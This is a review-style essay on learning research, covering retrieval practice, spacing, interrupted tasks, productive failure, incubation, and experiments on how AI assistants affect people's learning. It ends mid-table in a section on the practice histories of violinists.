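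### Dropping answers once you know them

Many students put a flashcard aside once they get it right. Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, tested this habit with 40 students, who learned 40 Swahili words in four rounds of study and testing. Once a student had recalled a word, the researchers either kept it in both study and testing for the later rounds or dropped it from study, from testing, or from both. They used the same rule for each student throughout.

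| After the first correct recall | Average number of study and test trials | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep studying and testing | 320 | about 80% |
| Stop studying, keep testing | 237 | about 80% |
| Keep studying, stop testing | 243 | 36% |
| Stop both | 155 | 33% |

By the end of the session, nearly all the students had recalled every word at least once. All four groups expected to remember about half of the words a week later. The two groups that kept testing themselves actually remembered more than twice as many as the other two, and the lowest score among their students (63%) was above the highest score in the other groups (60%). Further study of words that students already knew seemed to add nothing.

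Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork (2016), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, suspected that the timing had put further study at a disadvantage. When students stopped testing themselves on known words, the test periods became shorter, so the study periods came closer and closer together. In the 2008 experiment, the test periods shrank from 40 trials in the first round to about 12 in the third.

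Soderstrom and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with 64 students and got the same pattern. They then gave 36 other students a mixture of words, with a quarter following each rule, so that the time between study periods was the same for every word. These students remembered words they had kept only studying much better than words they had dropped completely (*d* = 0.89), and not significantly worse than words they had kept only testing. Recall practice still helped, since students remembered words kept in both parts better than words kept only in the study periods (*d* = 0.33), but the difference was far smaller than in 2008. Rereading a known answer can therefore be useful if enough time has passed.

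### Why recall strengthens memory

One explanation is that recall helps because it takes effort. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, from retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. They propose that recalling something adds most to storage strength when retrieval strength is low. Someone who manages with difficulty to explain why the sky is blue a week after reading about it would gain much more than someone who explains it a minute after reading.

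Several experiments fit this explanation. In one by Carpenter and DeLosh, described by Karpicke, people studied short lists of words and then either restudied them, picked them out from other words or recalled them without help. During practice, they recognised 89% of the words but recalled only 69%. On a final test five minutes later, people who had recalled the words scored 39% on average, compared with 34% after restudy and 28% after recognition. In another Carpenter and DeLosh experiment, people remembered words better after practising with fewer letters as a hint. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014), which pooled the results of many experiments, also found larger benefits from recall than from recognition.

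Difficulty helps only if people succeed at recalling the material, and the benefits are most reliable when they can recall more than 75% of it during practice. Karpicke also objects that this explanation doesn't account for how effort strengthens a memory.

Karpicke and his colleagues have proposed an account based on context. Like the multiscale context model of spacing, it assumes that people store details of the occasion along with what they learn. To recall something later, they think back to that occasion, and if they succeed, the memory then also includes details of the present one. A person who reads about the sky on a train and explains it to a friend in a kitchen can later recall the explanation by thinking of either setting. As evidence, Karpicke cites experiments in which asking people to remember when or where they had come across a word increased the benefit of recall.

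A competing account holds that people think of related ideas while they search for an answer, and that these ideas later help them find it. Someone trying to recall "bread" from the cue "basket" might think of eggs and fruit. Rowland found limited support for this account, and Karpicke reports that asking people to generate such related words did not help them as much as recall did. Karpicke is arguing for his own theory, but the results are hard to explain under the competing account.

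Unlike effort or context alone, the bifurcation model explains why rereading leads to better recall than testing after five minutes but worse recall after a week. It assumes that successful recall strengthens a memory more than rereading does, that failed recall without feedback doesn't strengthen it at all, and that all memories then weaken at the same rate.

Suppose a student has read ten facts, which now have strengths of 1 through 10, and can recall any fact with a strength of at least 4. Rereading adds 2 to the strength of every fact. Recalling a fact adds 6 to its strength, but the student can recall only the seven strongest facts. Over the next week, every fact loses 5.

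| | Reread all ten | Tried to recall all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths straight after practice | 3 to 12 | 1 to 3 for three facts, 10 to 16 for seven |
| Facts recalled straight after practice | 9 | 7 |
| Facts recalled a week later | 4 | 7 |

Rereading lifts two weak facts just over the threshold, but they soon fall below it again. Recall leaves the weak facts below the threshold but lifts the others well above it. The numbers are invented, but the model yields a testable prediction. If people recall nearly everything during practice, there are few weak facts for rereading to strengthen, so recall should have an advantage even on an early test. Karpicke cites several experiments with this result.

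The model doesn't explain why successful recall adds more strength than rereading, so it fits both the effort account and the context account. It also suggests that people who try to recall an explanation should then look up the parts they missed.

### How long to wait between reviews

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments in which people studied words, facts or texts for the same total time, either without a break or on separate occasions. Across 271 comparisons, people recalled 37% of the material after studying without a break and 47% after studying on separate occasions. Spacing made no difference or reduced recall in only 12 comparisons.

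The review also found that the best gap between study occasions grew with the delay before the final test. But that delay was less than a day in 80% of the experimental comparisons of different gaps, and more than a month in only 4%. The comparisons therefore offered little guidance on how to remember an answer for a year.

*Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) filled part of this gap with an online experiment. The 1,354 participants learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). In the first session, they practiced until they had answered every question correctly once. After a delay of between a few minutes and 105 days, they answered all the questions twice more and saw the correct answer each time. They took the final test between a week and almost a year later.

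| Delay before the final test | Best gap between the sessions (estimated) | Gap as a share of the delay | Increase in recall compared with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The increases are relative, so 111% means recall more than doubled. They are measured from no gap to the best gap the researchers tested, while the values in the second column come from curves fitted to the results.

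A student with a test next week should therefore review after a few days, and a person who wants to remember an answer for a year should wait about a month before reviewing. The exact day matters little. Recall falls only slowly beyond the best gap, so waiting too long reduces recall less than reviewing too soon. The researchers tried to reproduce these results with the Pavlik-Anderson model but could not get the best gap to both grow with the delay and shrink as a share of it.

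Each combination of gap and delay had between 23 and 79 participants, so the estimates are approximate. Many people dropped out of the longer schedules, although they did not differ detectably from those who stayed in age, gender or initial knowledge of the facts. The experiment covered only two sessions and facts with one-word answers. An explanation has several connected parts, and people may forget some of them sooner than others.

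### Successive relearning

Successive relearning combines recall with spacing. People practise a set of questions, checking their answers, until they have answered each one correctly once. They repeat this in several sessions on later days. The first session usually takes the longest. In the 2008 experiment by Cepeda and colleagues, for example, participants needed 61 to 96 attempts to answer each of the 32 questions correctly once.

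In successive relearning, people stop practising a question once they have answered it, but it comes back in the next session, when they may have forgotten the answer and can learn it again. Karpicke and Roediger's students dropped each word for good once they had recalled it, and a week later they remembered only a third of the list.

Cepeda and colleagues describe an early and unusually long study of this kind, published by Bahrick and colleagues in 1993. Four people learned foreign words and relearned them to a fixed standard in every session, with gaps of 14, 28 or 56 days between sessions. They took tests one to five years after the last session and remembered the most words when the gaps had been 56 days.

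However, the procedure makes the result hard to interpret. People forget more in 56 days than in 14, so they need more attempts to reach the same standard. The longer gaps therefore came with extra practice, and either could have improved memory. The 2008 experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the same number of attempts in the second session.

Relearning to a standard appeals to people learning on their own partly because the extra attempts at forgotten answers put most of their effort into the questions that need it. But sessions after long gaps take more time. A fair comparison would give two groups the same total study time, with one group relearning to a standard and the other reviewing every question equally often.

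### From the laboratory to the classroom

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people studied material chosen by researchers and had little reason to think about it afterwards. Students in school take notes, talk to each other and study before exams, so an extra test may make less difference for them.

Rowland's analysis excluded classroom studies because researchers have less control over what students do there. It included only experiments that compared a test with an equal amount of restudy, which is a demanding comparison. The average benefit of testing across 159 results was still *g* = 0.50, and 81% of the comparisons favoured testing.

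*The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) reviews 22 reports on spacing in real lessons, with more than 3,000 students. The studies used material from the students' own courses and gaps of at least a day. The average benefit over massed study was *d* = 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77), well below the 0.85 that Donoghue and Hattie reported in 2021 from classroom and laboratory studies combined.

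The benefits of spacing tended to be larger when the final test came later, as in the laboratory, and when students were at a higher level of education. They were smaller when students encountered the material more often, perhaps because of fatigue. These patterns are tentative because there were so few studies. Mawson and Kang also did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, a step they considered irrelevant to applied research. But poor design can exaggerate benefits in classroom studies as well as laboratory ones, so the average is less certain than its interval indicates.

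Spacing may also help less with skills than with facts. In an older review by Moss, which Cepeda and colleagues summarise, more than 80% of studies of verbal information found a benefit. Only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as arithmetic found one, and half found no effect.

The most cautious results on testing come from Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026), in *Testing frequency and student achievement*. They searched more than 100,000 records for studies in primary and secondary schools that changed how often students took tests, and analysed 59 of them. Nearly all used low-stakes practice tests. To keep the comparison fair, they left out studies whose final test repeated practice material that the control group had never seen.

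When the control group took no practice tests, the average effect size of testing was 0.22 in studies that compared different students and 0.46 in studies that compared the same students on tested and untested material. With an effect of 0.22, the average tested student would outscore about 59% of untested students. When the control group also took some tests, the estimates were still positive but not always statistically significant, and extra tests sometimes seemed to add less when the control group already had more of them. Results varied widely between studies.

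Dietrichson and colleagues also found signs that practice tests help less when the material is complex or when the alternative is a more active form of teaching. They call material complex when students must hold its parts in mind together. A student can learn twenty definitions one at a time, but to solve *a*/*b* = *c* for *a*, a beginner has to think about all three letters and the rule for rearranging them at once. The beginner may learn more from studying a solved example than from struggling to recall the method. The reviewers made these comparisons after the fact, so further experiments would have to confirm them before they could justify abandoning tests in algebra lessons.

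Tests also take time from teaching and may make students anxious. Only one of the studies reported effects on test anxiety, so the review can't show whether the gains in learning come with more anxiety.

### Two experiments without a testing effect

*Testing the testing effect on prolific* (2026) reports two failures to find the testing effect among participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

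In the first experiment, 67 students read texts about expressionist art and ancient Rome. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about definitions from one text and saw the correct answers, while for the other text they read a list of the definitions. On the final test, they averaged about 9.8 out of 20 for the text with questions and 9.6 for the text with the list. The article's written procedure places this test ten weeks after the first session, but its diagram shows one week.

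In the second experiment, 129 adults watched a short animation about how lightning forms. One group then wrote down everything they could remember, and the other watched the animation again. Two days later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they recalled.

The researchers think that the testing effect is real and that online participants may not have put in the sustained effort it requires, despite attention checks and fair pay. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't run the same procedure in a laboratory. Cepeda and colleagues also tested people online and found large spacing effects, with results close to those of their own laboratory study. Internet samples can therefore show some effects of review, at least when the facts are simple and the participants belong to a panel set up for repeated testing.

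The procedures may also have contributed to the null results. In the second experiment, everyone studied a written list of all 19 key ideas after the recall or the second viewing, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. In the first experiment, only 67 of the 120 eligible people who finished the first session provided usable data in the second session, and the multiple-choice questions required recognition more than recall.

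The same article describes a laboratory experiment by Redifer and colleagues in which undergraduates gained nothing from practising recall of a long and difficult academic text. Those who found the task more mentally demanding remembered less. Together with the school review, this suggests that difficult material may limit the testing effect more generally than online recruitment does.

### Recall practice and understanding

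To find out whether recall practice also improves understanding, researchers have to ask questions that students did not practise.

Karpicke describes an experiment that he and Janell Blunt published in 2011. Students read a scientific text and then either wrote down what they could remember or drew a concept map, a diagram in which lines connect related ideas. A week later, they answered questions about facts in the text and questions that required connecting ideas in ways the text had not. The students who had practised recall did better overall, although drawing a map might be expected to help more with new questions because it makes students think about how the ideas fit together.

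However, the students drew their maps with the text in front of them, so the comparison varied both the type of activity and whether the text was available. In 2014, Blunt and Karpicke separated the two by asking some students to draw maps from memory and others to draw while looking at the text. The students who worked from memory did better a week later. Students can therefore use concept mapping to practice recall. For example, someone who wants to understand the sky could draw the path of sunlight through the air from memory, then check the drawing against the explanation.

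Practice tests tend to help less with new kinds of question than with the kinds practised. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Pan and Rickard that found positive effects on transfer, especially when the practice was more elaborate and its format was similar to the final test's. In the Prolific experiment with the two texts, students practised only definitions, but in the final test they also had to apply the ideas to new situations. They scored no better on these application questions for the text they had practised than for the one they had not. If the aim is understanding, it is safer to practise explaining than to practise definitions.

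### When repetition strengthens an error

Repetition can also make people believe false statements. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how likely various plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students rated statements that appeared in every session as more likely to be true as the sessions went on, whether they were true or false, while their ratings of new statements did not rise. The usual explanation for this illusory truth effect is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

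Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeating a statement made it more believable, even when it contradicted a fact that participants knew, such as the name of the skirt that Scotsmen wear. Someone who often hears that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea may find this more convincing over time, even if they once read the correct explanation.

People who practise recall without checking their answers may make the same mistake each time, whereas rereading a reliable source shows them the right answer again. If recall strengthens whatever a person brings to mind, it could strengthen the mistake too. On multiple-choice tests, people may also pick a wrong option and later remember it as correct.

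*The critical role of retrieval practice in long-term retention* (2011) concludes that recall often helps without feedback but helps more with it. Karpicke's review describes an experiment by Kang, McDermott and Roediger in which students read long articles and then took either a short-answer test, on which they got 54% right, or a multiple-choice test, on which they got 86% right. They received no feedback, and three days later the multiple-choice group remembered more. In a second experiment, students saw the correct answers after the first test, and the group that had taken the harder short-answer test did better.

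Feedback doesn't always make a measurable difference. Butler and Roediger tested students' memory of videotaped lectures a month later and found no effect from having shown them the correct answers. The students had answered 68% of the short-answer questions and 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on the first attempt, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

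## Experiments on staying with an unsolved problem

Recall practice strengthens a learner's memory of an answer they have already seen. But many questions stay unanswered for an hour or a month. During that time, a person can keep working on the question, put it aside or ask someone else, and the choice may affect how well they later learn the answer.

### Interrupted tasks

In the 1920s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person carries it out. Two researchers he inspired tested the idea. Bluma Zeigarnik (1927) gave 32 people about twenty short tasks and interrupted half of them. When she later asked people what they had worked on, they named more interrupted tasks than finished ones. Maria Ovsiankina (1928) left people free to choose what to do after an interruption, and 91% went back to the task. The two findings became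 known as the Zeigarnik effect and the Ovsiankina effect.

Zeigarnik reported that people recalled interrupted tasks 1.9 times as well as finished ones. She calculated a ratio for each person and averaged the ratios, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose one person recalls six interrupted tasks and two finished ones, and another recalls two and six. Their ratios are 3 and 0.33, which average 1.67, although together they recalled eight tasks of each kind. Dividing the average number of interrupted tasks recalled by the average number of finished tasks recalled avoids this problem and reduces Zeigarnik's figure to 1.61.

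Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, calculated this second ratio for 38 publications and found an average of 0.99. People therefore remember an unfinished task about as well as a finished one. The ratio was 1.07 when researchers kept the atmosphere relaxed, 0.96 when it was neutral, and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as a measure of ability.

Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik's participants were unusually absorbed in their tasks because professors had great authority at the time and students were ambitious. This explanation fits poorly with the low ratio in the studies that stressed performance. It fits better with a 1953 experiment by Atkinson, in which people with a strong wish to achieve recalled more interrupted tasks under pressure (a ratio of 1.24). But that was one study of 83 people, and achievement motivation alone made little difference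 across seven publications.

The Ovsiankina effect has held up better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, which Ghibellini and Meier describe as well above the chance rate of 50%. However, people can either resume a task or not, and that doesn't make the two equally likely. Someone left alone with a half-finished jigsaw and nothing else to do may pick it up out of boredom. In one of the studies, people went on playing with puzzles they had already completed. The right baseline would be how often people in the same situation take up a similar task that nobody interrupted, which could be well below or well above 50%. Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that a baseline is hard to calculate and advise readers to treat the 67% as a rough indication.

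Some individual studies are more convincing than the average. Mahler found in 1933 that people returned to an interrupted task even when they could choose an interesting alternative. In 2020, Birk and colleagues used a message about a network problem to interrupt 875 people playing an online game, and asked them to wait for a minute. About 74% dismissed the message and kept playing. McGraw and Fiala found that people were less likely to resume a puzzle if they knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part, perhaps because the payment had become their reason for doing it.

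People may even resume a task they don't remember. In a 1969 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, some went back to a puzzle they could not recall starting. They had twenty minutes to fill, so boredom could again explain this.

Someone who leaves a question open therefore can't count on remembering it. They may well return to it if they come across it again, so leaving a written question or a half-drawn diagram where they will see it would help.

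### When the answer arrives after a failed attempt

One experiment in the meta-analysis had a much higher ratio than the others, 1.96. Alan Baddeley (1963) gave 28 members of the military twelve five-letter anagrams, with a minute for each. If they failed to solve one, he showed them the solution. When he then asked them to recall all the solutions, they remembered far more of the words they had failed to find than of the words they had found.

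Ghibellini and Meier consider Baddeley's result a different phenomenon, because seeing the solution ends the task. They suggest that people remembered the solutions because they had expected to succeed and were surprised to fail. Baddeley's procedure is more relevant to someone with an open question, because people struggle with the problem and then see the answer.

But the experiment can't show that the struggle caused the better memory. Which anagrams people failed depended largely on how hard the words were to find, and harder words may also be more distinctive. People also spent a full minute on each anagram they failed, and presumably less on those they solved. To separate these influences, researchers have to randomly assign the questions people attempt and give them the same total time on each.

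In *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) tested whether guessing wrong helps people learn the right answer. They used pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". For some pairs, people saw the first word, had eight seconds to guess the second, and then saw the whole pair for five seconds. For others, they studied the pair for all thirteen seconds. The guesses were nearly always wrong, and the researchers left out the few correct ones. People remembered more of the pairs they had guessed at, although they had seen the right answer for less than half as long.

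A guess has to be related to the answer to help learning. Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), in *Making Related Errors Facilitates Learning, but Learners Do Not Know It*, found that guessing helped with related word pairs but not with unrelated ones. A person who guesses "fish" for "whale" is already thinking about kinds of animal, which may help them connect "whale" with "mammal". The participants did not notice the benefit and tended to think that reading the pair had worked better.

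With word pairs, the advantage of guessing disappears if the answer is delayed, but Kornell (2014) found that it remains when people try to answer real trivia questions. People have little reason to keep a guess in mind when a cue like "whale" has no single right answer. Trying to answer a trivia question, which does have one, may make them more curious, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Guessing may therefore also help someone who thinks about a question on a walk and looks up the answer at home.

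After seeing the right answers, people are often more likely to correct mistakes they were confident about than mistakes they were unsure of (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2001). Someone who firmly believes that the sky reflects the sea may be startled to learn otherwise and pay close attention to the explanation. But even a surprising correction needs review. When Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested people again a week later, those who had forgotten the correction were especially likely to return to an error they had once been confident about.

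### Trying a problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur studies how students learn when they keep working on a problem they don't yet know how to solve, an approach he calls productive failure. In *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), he asked ninth-grade students to invent a measure of how consistently football players score from year to year. Hardly any student arrives at the standard deviation alone, but many find partial solutions, such as adding up the changes between years. A teacher then taught them the standard method. Other students had the lesson first and solved problems afterwards. Both groups calculated standard deviations about equally well, but the students who tried the problem first understood the concept better and did better on new kinds of problem.

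Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Solving problems first had an average advantage over teaching first of *g* = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and the advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. For children in second to fifth grade, the results favoured teaching first. Adjusting for unpublished studies raised the estimate to 0.87. Such adjustments usually lower an estimate, because studies that find no effect are the most likely to stay unpublished, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

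Critics object that many of these comparisons were unequal. In Kapur's design, the teacher compares the students' own attempts with the correct method and explains what each attempt misses. Students who have the lesson first have made no attempts, so they often get a standard explanation instead. If the students who try the problem first learn more, the cause may be the better lesson rather than the earlier struggle. A 2017 review by Loibl, Roll and Rummel supports part of this objection. It found that solving problems first mostly helped when the lesson built on students' solutions or the problem contained carefully contrasted cases, and seldom helped without either.

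In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020) report two experiments, with 64 and 71 fifth-grade pupils, on learning about the energy efficiency of lighting. They randomly assigned pupils to have a lesson either before or after trying to solve problems, and used the same materials for both groups. In both experiments, pupils who had the lesson first did better on problems like those in the lesson. With more complex material, they also did better on new kinds of problem. Nachtigall, Serova and Rummel (2020) tested productive failure with tenth-grade students learning social science research methods and found no advantage over teaching first.

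The age of the pupils probably explains some of this disagreement, since Sinha and Kapur also found that young children did better when the lesson came first. Prior knowledge may matter more than age. A fourteen-year-old who can calculate averages and differences knows enough to attempt a rough measure of consistency, and learns from each attempt something the measure must do. A ten-year-old facing several unfamiliar quantities at once may produce nothing the teacher can build on.

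### Taking a break

People who are stuck on a problem often put it aside, hoping the solution will come to them later. Psychologists call this incubation. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a problem for a few minutes, then one group takes a break while the other keeps working. Both groups get the same total working time.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found a small average benefit from taking a break from a problem (about *d* = 0.29). Breaks helped more with tasks that have many possible answers, such as thinking of uses for a brick, than with puzzles that have a single solution. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, which suggests that a break can't replace the initial work. Demanding activities during the break reduced the benefit, but with word puzzles, easy activities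 worked better than doing nothing.

The simplest explanation is that people get stuck on a wrong idea and need time to forget it. Someone who has spent five minutes rearranging an anagram around the letters "TH" may see other arrangements after lunch. Others think the mind keeps working on the problem while it wanders. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) reported in *Inspired by Distraction* that people had more creative ideas about a familiar problem after an easy task that let their minds wander. Murray, Liang and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between mind wandering and creativity in two later studies and found none.

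Sanders, Osburn and colleagues (2019) came closer to controlling what happens during the break. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, 57 people tried to solve puzzles in the evening, each puzzle paired with its own sound. While each person slept, the researchers quietly played the sounds of half the puzzles that person had failed to solve. The next morning, people solved 32% of these cued puzzles and 21% of the other unsolved ones. They solved more of the cued puzzles if they remembered them better, so the sounds may have helped mainly by keeping the puzzles' details in memory.

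These experiments measured whether people found a solution, and very few tested whether people remember a solution longer if they found it after a break. A break is also useful only if the person returns to the problem.

### Getting the answer from an AI assistant

People who are stuck can now get an answer to most questions in seconds, and several recent experiments have examined how this affects their own ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total.

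In the first experiment, people solved twelve increasingly hard fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant beside the problems, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The group that had had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

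Liu and colleagues excluded participants in a way that makes these figures unreliable. They removed everyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People who couldn't do fractions failed this requirement if they worked alone, but could easily meet it by copying from the assistant. As a result, the group without the assistant lost its weakest members, with 43 of its 163 people removed, compared with only 6 of 191 in the group with it.

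If everyone the researchers removed would have failed all three final problems, the average for everyone who started would be 185 × 0.57 / 191 ≈ 0.55 with AI and 120 × 0.74 / 163 ≈ 0.54 without it, and the difference would almost vanish. This is an extreme assumption, but the true effect was probably well below 17 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first took a short test without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of the people in one group and 13% in the other. People who had been given the assistant then solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the other group (*d* = −0.20). They skipped 10% compared with 7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, 168 people answered questions about texts, and the differences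 were larger in both solving (76% against 89%) and skipping (8% against 1%).

The results also depended on what people had asked the assistant for. At the end of the second experiment, people with access to the assistant reported how they had used it.

| Group in the second experiment | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |
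| Assistant, used mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Assistant, used for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Assistant, not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people without an assistant, and the loss was concentrated among those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people in the last row worked alone, like the people without an assistant, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for answers were probably less so.

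We can estimate how much of the gap this explains. If the assistant made no difference to people who used it for hints or not at all, the people who asked for answers would have solved about 75% of the final problems without it. Their loss would be about 10 percentage points, instead of the 12 that the table suggests. The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while people who had not asked solved 3.86.

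The final problems came right after a 10-to-15-minute session. People in the fraction experiments earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and skipping was the quickest way to finish. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed for a few minutes and try less hard, without having lost any ability. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could build up over months of daily use, but their experiments can't show whether they last until the next day.

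*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that found no clear loss. People again practised fractions, either alone or with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. On a test without help, those who had used the assistant got 62% right and those who had practised alone got 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the people with the assistant ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of Liu's participants used theirs mainly to get full answers.

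Maier and colleagues also tried to change how people used the assistant without restricting it. Between problems, some people read a message about how much help they had asked for so far and what this meant for their skills. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer. People who had asked for one answer asked for the next one too 70% of the time without the message and 56% of the time with it. Test scores also seemed to improve among people who read the message, though the evidence was borderline. Offering people more points for using less help had no clear effect on their test scores.

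### Tests after a week or more

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Barcaui's study of 120 people. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in traditional ways. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 did 48% better while practising mathematics but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version of the assistant that guided students towards the solution reduced the harm.

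Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay on it. Students in half of the laboratories were allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another a week later.

| | AI allowed | AI forbidden |
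|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the same day | 63.0% | 56.3% |
| Correct answers a week later | 54.6% | 49.5% |

The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations on both tests. Students who had been allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could account for up to a third of their advantage that day. Rule-breaking is a less plausible explanation for the second test, when the students had no access to AI.

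This result probably differs from Liu's because the assistant took over different work. People practised fractions by solving problems, so those who copied the answers did not practise. Contractor and Reyes's students had to read, search and write, and were tested on facts and mechanisms. Those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and looking for information, so they shifted time towards the part of the task that the test measured. They also used AI more often to explain concepts than to draft text.

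Contractor and Reyes compared students who had mainly used AI for explanations with those who had mainly let it write for them. On a test a week later, the first group's advantage was 0.29 standard deviations and the second group's was 0.19. Neither advantage was statistically significant, and students had again chosen how to use AI themselves. The essay results were clearer. Students who let AI write for them produced much better essays on the first day (0.54 standard deviations), but almost none of this advantage remained when they wrote alone a week later (0.02).

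*AI-Enabled Chess Training* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) reports the longest of these experiments, which recruited 216 chess club members for twelve weeks of training on a computer. The program alerted every player when a position contained an especially good move, and showed them the move afterwards if they missed it. One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

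Players with the button improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%. The gap remained in tests several weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, so it can't be explained by a brief disruption from losing the button. Because both groups had AI help, the comparison can't show whether AI harms learning overall. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that club members who didn't take part learned less than either group, but they had not been randomly assigned.

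INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players asked for the best move about 5 times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last. Many knew this was bad for their chess. The players also played 24% fewer training games, and some said using the button made winning less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have lowered the gain from 64% to about 49%. The remaining drop to 30% would come from learning less in each game. The drop was smaller for players who had spent more time on chess before the study, but it was no smaller for stronger players than for beginners.

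### When persistence pays

Asking for the best move did harm when the position was difficult for the player but within reach, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard. The players decided when to ask, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, but it agrees with the experiments on guessing and on productive failure. Struggling with a question helps when the learner can make some progress on it. A related guess or a rough measure of consistency counts as progress even if it is wrong, because the learner can then connect the correct answer to it or see how the two conflict.

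A person who knows that sunlight contains all colours could usefully spend ten minutes thinking about why the sky is blue. They might suspect that the air treats some colours differently, and then wonder why the sun looks yellowish. Someone who has never heard that white light is a mixture of colours has no way to begin, and would do better to read about light first. Training a model on its own attempts at a problem runs into a similar obstacle when every attempt fails.

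People also need to see the correct answer eventually. In the guessing experiments, they saw it within seconds or after a delay. In Kapur's classes, the teacher explained it, and the chess program showed players the moves they had missed. Without the correct answer, the person who suspects that the air absorbs the other colours might remember that idea instead.

None of these experiments shows how long a person should try before looking up the answer. The Wharton article suggests that a tutoring program could make students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limit how many they can request. The chess experiment tested neither rule. Its players pressed the button more often over the weeks, even though they wanted to improve and knew that the button was holding them back.

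## Practice histories of expert performers

The longest of the experiments on AI help followed chess players for twelve weeks, but becoming a chess master or a professional musician takes many years. Researchers can't assign children at random to ten years of violin practice, so they usually find people who are already good at something and ask how they practised.

### The Berlin violinists

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, argued that differences between experts come mostly from practice, not inborn talent. Experience alone did not seem to be enough. In one early study they cite, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their work by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when they were offered a bonus for better performance.

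Ericsson and colleagues proposed that people reach the highest levels through deliberate practice, which aims at a specific weakness and demands concentration, feedback and repeated attempts. A violinist practises deliberately when she picks out a bar she keeps playing out of tune, plays it slowly, listens for the error and tries again, but not when she plays through a favourite concerto for pleasure.

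*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) describes how the original study tested this idea. Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin nominated violin students who might become international soloists, and ten agreed to take part. The researchers matched these "best" violinists by age and sex with ten "good" ones from the same department. They added ten violinists from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mainly trained teachers.

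The violinists estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the instrument, and the researchers added up the yearly estimates. The violinists also kept a diary for a week, in 15-minute intervals, and rated activities from 0 to 10. Practising alone scored 9.8 for relevance to improvement and 8.0 for effort.

| Group | Hours alone by age 18 | Hours alone by age 20 |
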